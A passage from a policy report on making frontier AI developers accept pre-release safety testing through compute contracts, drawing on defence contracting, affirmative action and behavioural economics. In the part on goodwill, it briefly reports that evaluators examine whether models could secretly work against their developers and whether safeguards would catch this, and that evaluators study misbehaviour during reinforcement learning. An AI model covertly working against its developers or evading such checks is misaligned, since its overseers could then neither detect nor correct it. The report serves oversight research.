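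Brookfield would have a strong reason to pass the testing requirement on to its tenants. It expects the Paducah project to cost $100 billion, about 30% of it for building the data centre and power equipment and the rest for servers, chips and other equipment. If the state ended the lease, the servers could move elsewhere, but perhaps $30 billion of buildings and power equipment would be very hard to reuse. Brookfield and its partners would bear that loss even if a tenant had caused the breach, so Brookfield would want the right to fine or evict a tenant that released an untested model.

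The same threat could also stop the project from being built, because a lender might refuse to finance a $100 billion campus if one tenant could lose the site for everyone by releasing a model two weeks early. A fixed charge on the developer responsible for each missed day of testing would make the project easier to finance and would be easier for the state to use. The state could reserve termination for cases where a developer repeatedly refused to hand over its models and the landlord did nothing about it.

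Federal land may not give the state much bargaining power. RAND compared 31 candidate sites and found that nearly all lack enough existing generation for a gigawatt-scale data centre. The developer has to build the power supply, which costs about as much as the data centre itself. Perkins Coie was unsure whether developers would find even the existing lease terms commercially acceptable. A developer that disliked a testing clause could look for private land, where it would face many of the same problems but no such clause.

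Leases would also take years to have any effect. The Energy Department expects construction at Paducah to finish in 2031, and a clause that covered only models trained or run on the site might not produce any tests before the first buildings opened. The state could ask tenants to start testing when they signed, including models trained elsewhere, but it would then be asking for tests well before it had supplied the power.

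### Cloud providers as a channel

Some developers never lease public land but rent their chips from commercial clouds. A government could reach these developers through its agreements with cloud providers. In return for land, power or a subsidy, a provider would agree to put a testing clause in its contracts with customers who train large models. Before hosting a new model for public use, the provider could ask the customer for a certificate that the institute had the required time to test it. The provider would not do any testing itself.

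Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, offer many of the arguments for this route, although they propose a government scheme, not a contract. They want compute providers to have duties similar to those of banks, which must identify their customers and report suspicious ones. Providers already count chip-hours for billing and can use these to estimate how many calculations a customer has performed. They can also suspend access at any time, whereas a government that has allowed a company to buy chips can't easily get them back. Egan and Heim add that the scheme could help the US government check whether leading companies keep their voluntary commitments.

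Suppose the provider must act when a customer passes 10²⁶ calculations. A customer that uses 50,000 H100s for 60 days has bought 72 million chip-hours and, at the earlier rate, performed about 1.04 × 10²⁶ calculations. The provider can work this out without looking at the customer's data. It then asks whether the customer was training a model, since answering users' questions also uses chips, and tells the customer that the testing clause applies.

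Belfield goes further and would let governments make access to large concentrations of advanced chips conditional on accepting oversight, including safety tests. He argues that this is workable because few companies are capable of frontier training. He acknowledges that his case would be much weaker if developers found far more efficient methods or learned to spread their training across many locations.

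Developers could avoid a simple threshold by using more than one cloud. If the customer in the example bought half its chip-hours from Amazon and half from Microsoft, each provider would see only about 5 × 10²⁵ calculations, and neither would ask for a certificate. Egan and Heim therefore want providers to work with each other and with the government to catch evasion. The providers are competitors, so the government would have to explain what information they could share without breaking competition law.

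The largest gap is developers that own their chips. Google, for example, is both a cloud provider and a developer, and a duty to put terms in customers' contracts would not cover its own models. Egan and Heim suggest that a scheme could include computing power that technology companies use internally. A contract could cover that use only if Google also agreed to test its own models. Otherwise, a start-up that rented Google's chips would have to let the institute test its model, while Google could release a more capable model without that test.

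Providers may also be poor enforcers. A frontier developer can be a cloud company's largest customer, and cutting it off over a missed test would lose the provider a lot of revenue. Some providers also sell the developer's models, as Microsoft did when it reportedly ignored its own safety board. Others compete with the developer, which may not want a rival to know when its next model will be ready. The institute could address this concern by sending the provider a certificate without the model's name or results. The provider's financial interest in the developer is harder to deal with, because the state would have to watch the provider as well as the developer, and be willing to withhold the provider's land or subsidy when it failed to act.

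## Would a contract make the promises harder to break?

A testing clause gives a state the right to withhold chips or land, but officials still have to decide to use that right. The US government has written policy duties into ordinary contracts before. It requires defence contractors to protect sensitive data, and from 1965 to 2025 it required federal contractors to try to employ more minority workers. Officials checked few contractors in either programme, and the evidence on whether contractors changed their behaviour is mixed.

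### What a contract adds

A definite duty helps people inside the company who want to keep the promise. If a safety team asks to delay a launch until the institute has had its 20 days, colleagues can reply that the Seoul commitments only require what is "appropriate". They couldn't give that reply if a contract set a date and a price. Lenders and investors also commonly ask a company to confirm that it is not in breach of its major contracts, so a developer that skipped a test might have to tell them.

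The state can enforce the duty in court under existing contract law, without a new statute, provided the agency had the power to agree to the clause. If the contract allows it, the state can also suspend the supply of chips without going to court, and a developer that thinks the suspension was wrong would then have to sue.

A contract also binds the company regardless of who runs it. Dario Amodei signed Anthropic's memorandum with the British government, and a successor could ignore it without legal consequences. A testing duty in a compute contract would still apply under a new chief executive. The contract would normally stay in force if a buyer acquired the whole company, but a buyer that took only the models and the staff might not be bound. The draft clause covers the developer's affiliates and partners, and it should also cover buyers.

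In the United States, a contract can make it expensive to lie about testing. The False Claims Act, a law against defrauding the federal government, applies to anyone who knowingly uses a false statement to get federal money or property. The government can recover three times its loss, plus a penalty for each false claim. An employee who knows of the fraud can sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of what is recovered.

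Suppose an agency holds back $20 million of chip time until the developer certifies that the institute had its model for the full testing window. If the certificate is false, and a court treats the whole $20 million as the government's loss, the developer could owe $60 million. Complying would have cost the developer $12 million in the earlier example, so a 20% chance of having to pay the $60 million would be enough to deter a false certificate.

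The developer's lawyers would probably dispute the size of the loss, and perhaps whether chip time counts as property. In a land lease they would have another argument, because the developer pays the government. The Act punishes lies, so a developer that admitted skipping a test would owe only what the contract provided. Britain has no close equivalent, although a false statement can lead to a claim for misrepresentation or a prosecution for fraud.

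### What a contract does not supply

An official who manages a compute programme has good reasons to ignore a breach. Suspending a developer leaves expensive chips idle, risks a lawsuit, and embarrasses whoever announced the partnership. If the official does nothing, the government mainly goes without information it never had, and few people will notice.

The penalty may also be too small to outweigh the gain from an early release. The model in the earlier example earned $3 million a week. If it earned $300 million a week, a four-week delay would cost $1.2 billion. Even if the developer were certain to lose $60 million in present and future compute by releasing early, it would earn that much in about a day and a half.

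A contract also does not protect the testing duty from the government itself, which can waive a breach or agree with the developer to amend the clause. The government can even waive a breach unintentionally. If the institute accepts three models that each arrive a week late and says nothing, the developer may argue the fourth time that the government no longer insists on the deadline. A term under which silence is not a waiver helps, but courts sometimes disregard such terms.

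Tolerating breaches can also weaken a fraud case, because a false statement must be material, meaning it could have influenced the government's decision to pay. In *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016), the US Supreme Court held that if the government pays a claim in full while knowing that the contractor broke a requirement, that is very strong evidence that the requirement was not material. An agency that knowingly paid in full despite missed tests for two years might struggle to sue over a false certificate in the third.

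### The defence cybersecurity clause

Defence contractors often keep sensitive but unclassified government information, such as engineering drawings, on their own computers. The Defense Department's standard clause for protecting it is DFARS 252.204-7012. The current text, *Safeguarding Covered Defense Information and Cyber Incident Reporting* (2024), requires contractors to follow NIST SP 800-171, a security standard written by the agency that houses the American AI institute. They had until 31 December 2017 to implement it. They must also report cyber incidents within 72 hours, give the department access to equipment it needs for an investigation, and include the clause in relevant subcontracts.

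This is far more definite than any of the public AI testing agreements, and it allows for exceptions. A contractor can ask the department's chief information officer to agree that a requirement doesn't apply, or that another measure works equally well.

In July 2019, more than eighteen months after the deadline, the DoD Inspector General's *Audit of Protection of DoD Controlled Unclassified Information on Contractor-Owned Networks* still reported deficiencies at the nine contractors that auditors had assessed from their sample. The problems included weak passwords, missing multifactor authentication (a second proof of identity at login) and unfixed software vulnerabilities.

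The audit of nine companies doesn't give a national compliance rate, because the auditors did not choose a statistically representative sample of the 12,075 contractors with contracts worth at least $1 million. A company could also count as deficient for faults in only a few of the standard's 110 controls. The audit did not compare these contractors with similar companies that weren't bound by the clause, so the clause may have improved security even though none of the nine met it in full.

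The audit's findings about the government were worse. The auditors had picked 26 contractors but had to drop 17 because the contract had expired, the contractor held no sensitive information, or the information was on government systems. Contracting offices did not always know which contracts involved sensitive information, and they had no process for checking that contractors protected it. In one case, classified information was left unprotected on a commercial cloud and a webmail server for almost two years because neither the contractor nor the responsible agency acted promptly. The agency's director later reviewed the contracting officer's performance and saw no reason to take action.

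The department tightened its rules in September 2020, when it told contracting officers to verify compliance. In 2022 the DoD Inspector General again found that officers had not done so, and noted that the new rule covered only contracts awarded or extended after 30 November 2020. According to the audit's summary, five of the contractors audited had not used automated controls to restrict removable storage such as USB drives, and four had left inactive user accounts open.

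The date limit matters for compute because if a government signed a 30-year land lease with a weak testing clause, a better standard clause adopted in the third year would not automatically apply to it. The defence clause partly avoids this problem because it refers to an outside standard, in the version in force when the government invites bids. But the department can change which version applies, and a later notice, which ND-ISAC's *Class Deviation—Safeguarding Covered Defense Information and Cyber Incident Reporting* summarises, holds contractors to Revision 2 instead.

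### Scores that contractors give themselves

Under the 2020 rule, most contractors could satisfy the department by assessing themselves. A contractor started with 110 points, subtracted some for each control it lacked, and posted the result in a government database. A contracting officer could then confirm that a score existed without knowing whether it was right.

The Justice Department can use the False Claims Act against contractors that inflate their scores. It pursues these cases through its Civil Cyber-Fraud Initiative, according to Mondaq's *Department Of War Immediately Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements* (2026). In June 2026, the contractor LOGZONE settled such a case for $507,144 after giving itself a perfect score of 110, according to Kiteworks, a company that sells secure data-sharing software.

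A settlement of half a million dollars may not be much of a deterrent. The US Small Business Administration has put the cost of meeting the department's cybersecurity programme at close to $600,000 for some companies. LOGZONE's costs may have been far lower, but a company with costs near $600,000 could pay a similar settlement and still spend less than it would have on complying, at least before legal fees, damage to its reputation and the cost of fixing the problem afterwards. A developer whose model earned $3 million a week would make half a million dollars in about 28 hours.

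Surveys suggest that many contractors could not prove their scores. In Kiteworks' *273 DIB Contractors Reveal CMMC 2.0 Readiness Gaps*, 96% were confident that their score would survive scrutiny, but only 29% had both a current submission and the other evidence that Kiteworks looked for. Cybersecurity Dive (2026) reports that in a survey by the security company CyberSheath, the share of contractors with high confidence in their own assessments fell from 94% in 2024 to 89% in 2025 and 65% in 2026. Only 1% said they were fully ready for an outside assessment, and the average score had reached just 51. Both companies sell help with compliance, so they benefit from bad news. But confidence fell as outside assessments approached, perhaps because contractors looked harder at their own systems once they expected somebody else to look.

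### Outside certification, and its suspension

The department introduced the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) in 2020 to address unreliable scores, and revised it in 2021. According to MeriTalk's *DOD Suspends CMMC Phase 2 Requirements* (2026), the first phase began on 10 November 2025 and still relied on self-assessment. The second phase was due to start on 10 November 2026 and would have required many contractors to get certified by an outside assessor before winning a contract.

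Outside assessors seem to find things that contractors miss. In a 2026 industry study covered by MeriTalk, only 63% of the contractors that had gone through an outside assessment said they passed on the first attempt, even though almost all of those assessed had paid an advisory firm or service provider to help them prepare. They were also presumably some of the better-prepared companies, since certification was not yet compulsory.

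The department suspended the second phase on 13 July 2026, four months before it was due to begin and about eight and a half years after the deadline in the original clause. Holland & Knight's *DOW Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements* (2026) describes the two memoranda that did this, one of which told contracting officers how to handle open bids and existing contracts. The law firm expected officials to amend the existing contracts. Contractors must still protect the data to the same standard, assess themselves and follow the 72-hour reporting rule, but most will not need an independent assessor to confirm their security.

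The department argued, reasonably, that compliance costs were driving innovative companies out of defence work, and the Small Business Administration's figure suggests that some small contractors faced very large bills. SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026) reports that the department received more than 1,100 responses to its request for comments and that over half supported the suspension, though the respondents were mostly companies that would have had to pay for compliance. By late October the department's task force had outlined some short- and medium-term steps, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026).

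Many contractors carried on anyway. A survey by Redspin, a company whose staff do these assessments, found that 78.2% of respondents had a certificate or were still working towards one. MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* (2026) adds that only 23.3% of prime contractors, which deal directly with the department, were relaxing the requirement for their subcontractors, while 39.5% had not decided. A duty passed down a chain of contracts can therefore outlast the government's interest in it, at least for a few months. The landlord of a federal data-centre site might likewise keep a testing requirement for its tenants after officials stopped asking for it, if it expected a later administration to bring the requirement back.

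### Affirmative action through federal contracts

The older programme began in September 1965, when President Lyndon Johnson signed Executive Order 11246. The order required federal contractors to take active steps to prevent discrimination in employment. A company with at least 50 employees and a contract worth at least $50,000 had to compare its workforce with the qualified workers available locally, set goals for closing any gap, and make a "good faith" effort to reach them.

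Officials seldom used their strongest power, which was to bar a company from federal contracts. According to *The Persistent Effect of Temporary Affirmative Action* (Miller, 2017), they had barred only 43 companies by 2001, although more than 500,000 had been contractors since 1972. About 60% of the barred companies later returned, typically after less than a year. In 2004, a busy year, officials reviewed about 1% of the covered workplaces and collected $34.5 million in settlements for more than 9,000 workers.

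Miller nonetheless found that the order worked. He used the annual reports on race and occupation that large private employers file with the government, covering 1978 to 2004. It would have been misleading simply to compare contractors with other companies, since they might differ in many other ways. He instead followed 36,030 workplaces from before their company's first observed federal contract until after its last, and compared them with more than 160,000 workplaces whose companies never appeared as contractors. His main equation was:

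share(i,t) = α(i) + λ(r,t) + γX(i,t) + Σ θ(j)D(i,t,j) + ε(i,t)

The left side is the percentage of workers at workplace i in year t who are Black. The term α(i) covers what stays constant at the workplace, λ(r,t) covers changes in its region that year, X is the workplace's size, and ε is everything left over. D equals 1 when year t is j years from the first contract, and 0 otherwise. The numbers of interest are the θ(j), which measure how far the Black share has moved compared with the year before the contract.

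Before the first contract, the share of Black employees was flat relative to the comparison group. It then began to rise, and was about 0.8 percentage points higher after five years. In a workplace of 170 people, roughly the average in this sample, that is one or two more Black employees. Miller calculates that a rise of 0.8 to 1.3 points across the whole American workforce would have closed the gap in joblessness between Black and white people.

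The share also kept rising after the contracts ended, by another 0.8 points over the next five years. Miller checked whether employers were hoping for new contracts, and found the increase was just as large at companies that never won another. His preferred explanation is that the order led employers to invest in better ways of choosing staff, such as trained recruiters, job tests and links with schools, which made sense to keep using once they were paid for. He could not rule out other explanations, such as employers changing their beliefs about Black workers.

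Later evidence is much less encouraging. In *Is Affirmative Action in Employment Still Effective in the 21st Century?*, Amano-Patiño, Aramburu and Contractor (2022) linked employment records from 19 states to federal contracts and audits for companies that became contractors between 2001 and 2014. They found no significant effect. Their estimates rule out an increase of more than about 0.7% in the share of minority workers, whereas Miller's 0.8 points is a rise of about 6% in the Black share. They also compared contracts just above and below the $50,000 threshold, to separate the effect of the hiring plan from that of winning government work, and again found no significant effect.

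Even audits made no measurable difference in this later period. In an early draft, Amano-Patiño and colleagues blamed weak enforcement, noting that the responsible office lost 28% of its staff between 2001 and 2010. Their current abstract describes a gap between complying with the law as written and making changes that affect the workforce. Both explanations could be true, because an auditor with little time can more easily check that a company has a plan than whether the plan has changed its hiring.

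Enforcement may explain some of the difference over time. Several earlier studies found that the order had little effect in the 1980s, after the Reagan administration cut the enforcement office's funding, though Miller disputes this. He found larger gains at companies with several workplaces, which officials had historically been more likely to audit. None of these studies randomly assigned contracts or budgets, so the link between enforcement and results is plausible but not certain.

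On 21 January 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14173, which revoked Executive Order 11246 and ended a duty that had reached about a fifth of American workers. The new order also used contracts to pursue a policy. It told agencies to make contractors certify that they ran no diversity programmes that the administration considered illegal, and agree in advance that compliance with anti-discrimination law was material to the government's decision to pay. A testing clause could include the same kind of agreement, which would make it harder for a developer to argue later that the tests had never really mattered to the government.

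### How far AI testing resembles these programmes

The Defense Department had more than 12,000 sizeable contractors to monitor, while perhaps a dozen developers train the models that the institutes most want to test. An institute with a small team of inspectors could examine every developer each year, instead of 1%. It would also know which companies to ask, which the Defense Department's contracting offices often did not.

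But the small number of leading AI developers also protects them. The Defense Department can replace most of its small contractors. If it barred a leading AI developer, it might lose access to the best model for some task, and the developer would know that. Officials barred fewer than one in ten thousand contractors under Executive Order 11246, even though most were replaceable, so they seem unlikely to bar a company the government depends on.

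The supplier of compute also wants the developer to succeed, perhaps more than a defence buyer does. An energy department that leases land for a data centre wants a tenant that will fill the building, and a science ministry that lends chips to a national start-up wants it to produce a famous model. The Defense Department gave up outside certification partly because it wanted more companies and faster deliveries. A compute agency under pressure to catch up with China could make the same argument for giving up a 20-day testing window, and might sincerely believe it.

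The biggest difference from defence contracts may be how easily breaches can be detected. An auditor can visit a defence contractor's office and try a weak password, but many breaches of a testing clause would be visible only to the developer's own staff.

| Breach | Could the institute notice? | Evidence that would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Developer releases a model to the public without submitting it | Yes | The release date and the institute's records |
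| Developer gives an untested model to a few business partners | Only if a partner talks | Contracts with the partners, server logs |
| Developer supplies a weaker version for testing | Sometimes, if the public version scores much higher | A stored copy of each version |
| Developer calls a major update minor | Only by testing the update | The developer's own test results |
| Developer denies that it used public chips to train a model | Rarely; the supplier sees chip use, but may not know which model it served | Training records |
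| Engineers keep quiet about a method that makes the model perform better | Hardly ever | Internal messages, or an employee who reports it |

False certification liability could help with breaches that outsiders can't see, because an employee who reports one may receive a share of the money recovered. However, someone first has to sign a statement precise enough to prove false. "The version we supplied on 3 March scored within two percentage points of the released version on the tests in Schedule B" would be much easier to disprove than a vague statement such as "We cooperated fully with testing."

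Miller's finding about persistence might partly apply here. A developer that has built a secure system for testers, written standard documents and assigned engineers to answer questions can run its next test more cheaply, so it may keep testing after the contract ends. But waiting four weeks to release a model costs money every time, whereas better recruitment may have paid for itself.

### When hardening is real

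A contract is most likely to change behaviour if the developer loses something when officials do nothing. Under the defence clause, a contractor kept its contract and its payments while nobody checked its passwords. A holdback can create that loss if the remaining chips stay switched off until the institute certifies that it received the right model on time. An official who wanted to excuse the developer would then have to amend the contract or sign a false certificate, and either would leave a record. The institute should have about five days to sign the certificate or explain its refusal. Without that deadline, a shortage of testers could deprive a developer of chips it had earned.

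The institute also needs evidence that doesn't depend on the developer's word. It could record a digital fingerprint of the version it tests, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. The contract could then let an inspector compare this fingerprint with that of the released version. A mismatch would show that the developer had a change to explain, but it would not prove that the model had become more dangerous, since developers make harmless changes until just before release.

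It would help if someone other than the chip supplier decided whether a breach had occurred. In the first years of Executive Order 11246, thirteen contracting agencies enforced it themselves, and the quality varied widely. In 1978, the Carter administration moved enforcement to a single office in the Labor Department. For compute, the institute could decide whether the developer had breached the clause, and the contract could require the supplier to apply a penalty from an agreed schedule. The supplier could still delay, but it could no longer claim that it had seen no breach.

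Protecting a clause from the government is harder. The contract could require the agency to publish every waiver, with reasons, within ten days. In England, the contract might also give an independent body with an interest in safety the right to enforce the clause. English law allows this, and it restricts the parties' freedom to change a term once the outsider has accepted or relied on it. Ministers may not want to let an outsider sue over their decision to be lenient. American courts are generally reluctant to let outsiders enforce government contracts. Neither measure would stop a government from leaving the clause out of its next contract.

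The developer must also still need what the state supplies. A start-up halfway through training on public chips would probably obey a clause with a large holdback, a clear deadline and an institute that checks compliance. A leading developer with its own data centres might obey the same clause to avoid bad publicity or stay on good terms with officials, but it would have those reasons under a memorandum too. The contract adds little for that developer unless it covers something scarce, such as a gigawatt of power that would take years to find elsewhere.

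## Would a contract crowd out goodwill?

Developers already give some outside testers more than the draft clause would require. If a contract made them stop, a government could gain a firm right to 20 days with a finished model and lose the earlier, more candid help that developers now volunteer. Experiments on individuals and a well-known economic model suggest this could happen, but studies of companies are more reassuring.

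### What goodwill buys

Goodwill here means any help a developer gives beyond its legal duties, whatever its motives. Some of it would be hard to write into a contract. For example, an engineer might send testers an unfinished model they did not know existed, or call them because a training run has produced something odd. If the engineer did neither, the developer would not have broken the draft clause, and the testers would probably never find out.

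The independent evaluator METR has received a good deal of this help. For its June test of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave it access to the final model, a "railfree" version, and the raw chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it answers), along with a set-up guide and updated answers to a questionnaire (METR, 2026). For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave access to their most capable internal models and shared private information about how their staff used and monitored AI. A clause that takes effect only before a release would not cover a model that a developer keeps for its own use.

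Anthropic went further in October 2026, a month after Dario Amodei pledged to let outside evaluators work inside the company. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees now have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic cannot veto their findings on risks and incidents. It can require narrow redactions, but METR can object to these in public. Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with the METR team as they would with a colleague, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. A contract could require a company to give evaluators office space and system access, but it could hardly make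 staff talk to them freely.

OpenAI announced agreements with four evaluators on 16 November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* says the evaluators' access can include unfinished versions of models, source code, training data, monitoring systems and conversations with the researchers responsible. Thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* and Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA* (2026) describe how the details differ between evaluators.

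| Evaluator | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers' intentions, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; they must agree models, periods and questions with OpenAI, which selects the staff they can speak to |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding good results) | Narrower than METR's own proposal; scope of a second assessment still under discussion |
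| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results about models that only OpenAI uses |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though Goodfire will publish some |

The public description of the 2024 memoranda mentions only access to major new models before and after release. These newer evaluators can study training data and models still in training, perhaps months before release. The unpublished pages of the memoranda may also allow some of this, but NIST's accounts of the tests that followed don't mention it.

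OpenAI's terms still fall short of Sam Altman's September promise to match Anthropic's pledge of employee-level access. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI can choose which staff the assessors speak to and, in many cases, approves each member of their teams. thezvi quotes Mikita Balesni, a former OpenAI researcher who had watched outside auditors bargain for small improvements in access. Balesni asked colleagues why this bargaining was happening at all, given Altman's promise, and nobody had a good answer.

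Developers were also under heavy pressure to cooperate. Shortly before the November announcement, California sued OpenAI over its safety record, citing the Hugging Face attack and dozens of other incidents. OpenAI linked its new agreements to the White House Accord. thezvi comments that nobody was forcing OpenAI to do anything, which is legally true. But a company that gives testers access partly to avoid something worse may have less spontaneous goodwill for a contract to crowd out.

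The current arrangements already include binding terms, though many of these restrict the testers. METR worked on GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the account METR published. Reuters saw a contract that can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent, according to The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict editorial control as late as 5 October, according to the same article. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not asking to approve the full text of reports. Binding terms and deep access can evidently coexist. This may be because the current terms protect the developer, which gives the access, whereas a testing clause would put most of the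 duties on the developer.

### What a penalty tells people

The best-known evidence that a penalty can backfire comes from ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel. Parents had to collect their children by four o'clock, but their contract did not specify what would happen if they were late. Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine is a Price*, counted late parents for four weeks, then introduced a fine in six randomly chosen centres of 10 shekels (about $2.70) for each child whose parents came at least ten minutes late. They removed the fine twelve weeks later. The averages below come from their results for each centre.

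| Late pick-ups per centre per week | Weeks 1–4 (no fine) | Weeks 5–16 (fine in six centres) | Weeks 17–20 (fine removed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with the fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres without it | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Lateness doubled, and it did not fall when the fine ended. *Is a Fine Still a Price?*, by Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues, describes a popular explanation that the fine turned the teacher's extra time into a commodity. Parents who had felt they were imposing on the teacher could now feel they were paying for a service.

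Gneezy and Rustichini also offer an explanation that doesn't require parents' feelings to have changed. Before the fine, a parent who was often late did not know whether the centre would do nothing, expel the child, or respond in some other way. Parents could infer from the fine that 10 shekels was the worst that could happen. They would still believe this after the fine was removed, which would explain why they kept coming late.

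A developer that skips a voluntary test today faces a similar uncertainty. It might get one bad headline, or the government might restrict its model, as it did with Anthropic's. A clause that charged $500,000 for each missing day could make the decision easier. If a model earned $3 million a week, skipping ten business days of testing would cost the developer $5 million in charges and bring in $6 million in revenue. The developer could pay the charge, release the model two weeks early and feel that it had honoured the contract.

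"A Fine Is a Price" does not claim that every fine increases lateness, and it suggests that a very large one would stop lateness altogether. Delays fell when a French city fined late parents at its day-care centres. Parents had helped plan the scheme, and the city justified it by the trouble that lateness caused staff. The fine rose with the length of the delay and the parents' income, and the city could exclude a child as a last resort. Nobody can tell from one city which of these features mattered most, but a testing clause could copy all of them. It could scale the daily charge to the model's revenue and state that paying it does not protect the developer from stronger measures.

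### Being told to do the minimum

A requirement can reduce cooperation even if it comes with no penalty. In *The Hidden Costs of Control*, Falk and Kosfeld (2006) paired people in a laboratory and gave one of each pair, the agent, 120 points. Every point the agent gave up was worth two to the other person, the principal. The principal first chose whether to impose a minimum transfer, which was 10 points in one version.

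Agents gave an average of 23 points when the principal left them free and 17.5 when the principal imposed the 10-point minimum. The minimum got more from the least generous agents, but others who would have given well over 10 points gave less, apparently because they felt distrusted. Most principals seem to have anticipated this reaction, since more than two-thirds left the agent free, even though a purely selfish agent would have given 10 points if forced and nothing if left free.

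The loss depended on the level of the minimum. When it was 20 points, the two averages were close, because even an offended agent had to give a substantial amount. If this carries over to testing, a weak clause is the most dangerous kind. A clause requiring five days of access through a chat window might annoy a developer that would have given 30 days and an unrestricted model. If the developer then did only what the clause required, the institute would get very little.

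Other researchers who repeated the experiment found the same hidden cost, but it was usually smaller and did not outweigh the benefit of the minimum. The hidden cost also seems to depend on whether people regard the control as fair. *Legitimacy of Control* (Schnedler and Vadovic, 2007) found lower hidden costs when the control was not aimed at one particular agent, or when it protected something the principal already owned. In another experiment, the hidden cost disappeared when the minimum bound both parties.

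A testing clause could meet these conditions fairly easily. If it appeared in every compute contract, no developer could take it as an accusation aimed at it. The draft also requires the institute to start on time and return its findings, so both sides have minimum obligations. A company would probably react much worse to the same wording if officials had written it for that company alone after a quarrel.

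### Who gets the credit for cooperation

Contracts can also affect what each side learns about the other. In *The Effects of Contracts on Interpersonal Trust*, Malhotra and Murnighan (2002) ran two laboratory experiments in which people dealt repeatedly with a partner under either a binding or a non-binding contract, which the researchers later removed. People whose partner had cooperated under a binding contract tended to attribute the cooperation to the contract, so they trusted the partner less after it was removed. Those with non-binding contracts were more likely to conclude that their partner was trustworthy.

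In the same way, the institute learns something about a developer's attitude when the developer volunteers an unfinished model under a memorandum, but if a contract required it, the institute would learn mainly that the developer was complying with the contract. Magee, in an article on this research for nonprofit managers, quotes Malhotra's warning that very detailed contracts take away people's ability to go out of their way to cooperate, experiment and adjust. Testing needs all three, because nobody knows in advance which capability of a new model will be alarming.

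This experiment and the day-care study suggest that withdrawing a rule does not automatically restore the earlier behavior. A government that tried a testing clause for two years and then dropped it could end up with less cooperation than if it had never started. This is a real possibility in the United States, given how often the arrangements changed in 2026.

But not everything in a contract has to be enforceable. In *Norms and Contracting*, Kessler and Leider (2012) let people make simple agreements before playing one of four games. The most effective agreement always included an unenforceable "handshake" promise to do what was best for both sides, and in three of the games the handshake alone did at least as well as any other agreement. They argue that contracts establish the norms of a relationship and that people dislike departing from those norms. So a compute contract could keep its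 enforceable terms short and attach a page of unenforceable intentions, such as telling the institute within two days about any capability that surprises the training team. The developer's engineers would then at least know what both sides had hoped for.

### How a better fallback can end cooperation

Goodwill can also collapse between parties who care only about money. Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1994), in *Subjective Performance Measures in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, analysed a firm that promises bonuses for good work that no court could measure. The firm could save money by refusing to pay, but its workers would never believe such a promise again. It has a reason to keep its word only if:

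gain from cheating ≤ (value of cooperation − value of the fallback) / r

The two values are yearly amounts. The fallback is what the party would get each year once trust was gone, and r is the interest rate at which it discounts the future. Dividing by r converts a yearly loss into a single sum in today's money.

To apply this to testing, suppose informal cooperation with an institute is worth $5 million a year to a developer, mainly because the testers find flaws before customers do. In return, the developer tells the testers about weaknesses they might have missed. It could hide one of these, release a model sooner and earn an extra $10 million. If the institute found out, it would offer only the bare minimum from then on, which is worth $3.5 million a year to the developer. At an interest rate of 10%, losing $1.5 million every year is the same as losing $15 million today. That is more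 than the $10 million gain, so the developer stays honest.

Now the state adds a testing clause that obliges the institute to start promptly and return its findings on time. Even a developer the institute no longer trusts will get a service worth perhaps $4.2 million a year. Cheating would then cost the developer only $0.8 million a year, or $8 million in present value, so the developer hides the weakness. The institute can foresee this and stops relying on informal help. The developer ends up with $4.2 million a year from the contract instead of $5 million from cooperation, even though the contract improved its fallback.

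With these numbers, any fallback between $4 million and $5 million has this effect, because it is enough to end the informal cooperation but not enough to make up for losing it. Below $4 million, the cooperation survives. Above $5 million, the contract provides more than goodwill did, so the developer loses nothing by relying on it.

The contract may also change the other quantities. The draft clause bars a developer from releasing its model until the testing window closes, so hiding a weakness would save it less time. If this cut the gain from cheating to $6 million, the developer would stay honest even with the better fallback. A reliable timetable could also make the informal help more valuable, since testers who no longer had to chase basic documents could work on harder questions.

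| Situation | Gain from cheating | Cost of losing trust, in today's money | Informal cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorandum only | $10 million | $15 million | Holds |
| Contract raises the fallback to $4.2 million a year | $10 million | $8 million | Breaks down |
| Same contract, and fixed dates reduce the gain | $6 million | $8 million | Holds |
| Same contract, and cooperation becomes worth $5.6 million a year | $10 million | $14 million | Holds |
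| Memorandum only, with an interest rate of 20% | $10 million | $7.5 million | Breaks down |

Baker, Gibbons and Murphy found that a sufficiently good formal contract can make every informal one unworkable, but that in some cases a combination of the two succeeds where neither would alone.

The last row of the table is a reason not to assume that the present goodwill will last. A party that doubts the relationship will continue has less to lose by cheating, much as it would if interest rates were higher. The American institute lost two directors in 2026, so a developer might reasonably care less about its reputation there than with the British institute. A contract that guaranteed several years of testing could help restore some of the developer's concern for the future of the relationship.

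### Trust and contracts between companies

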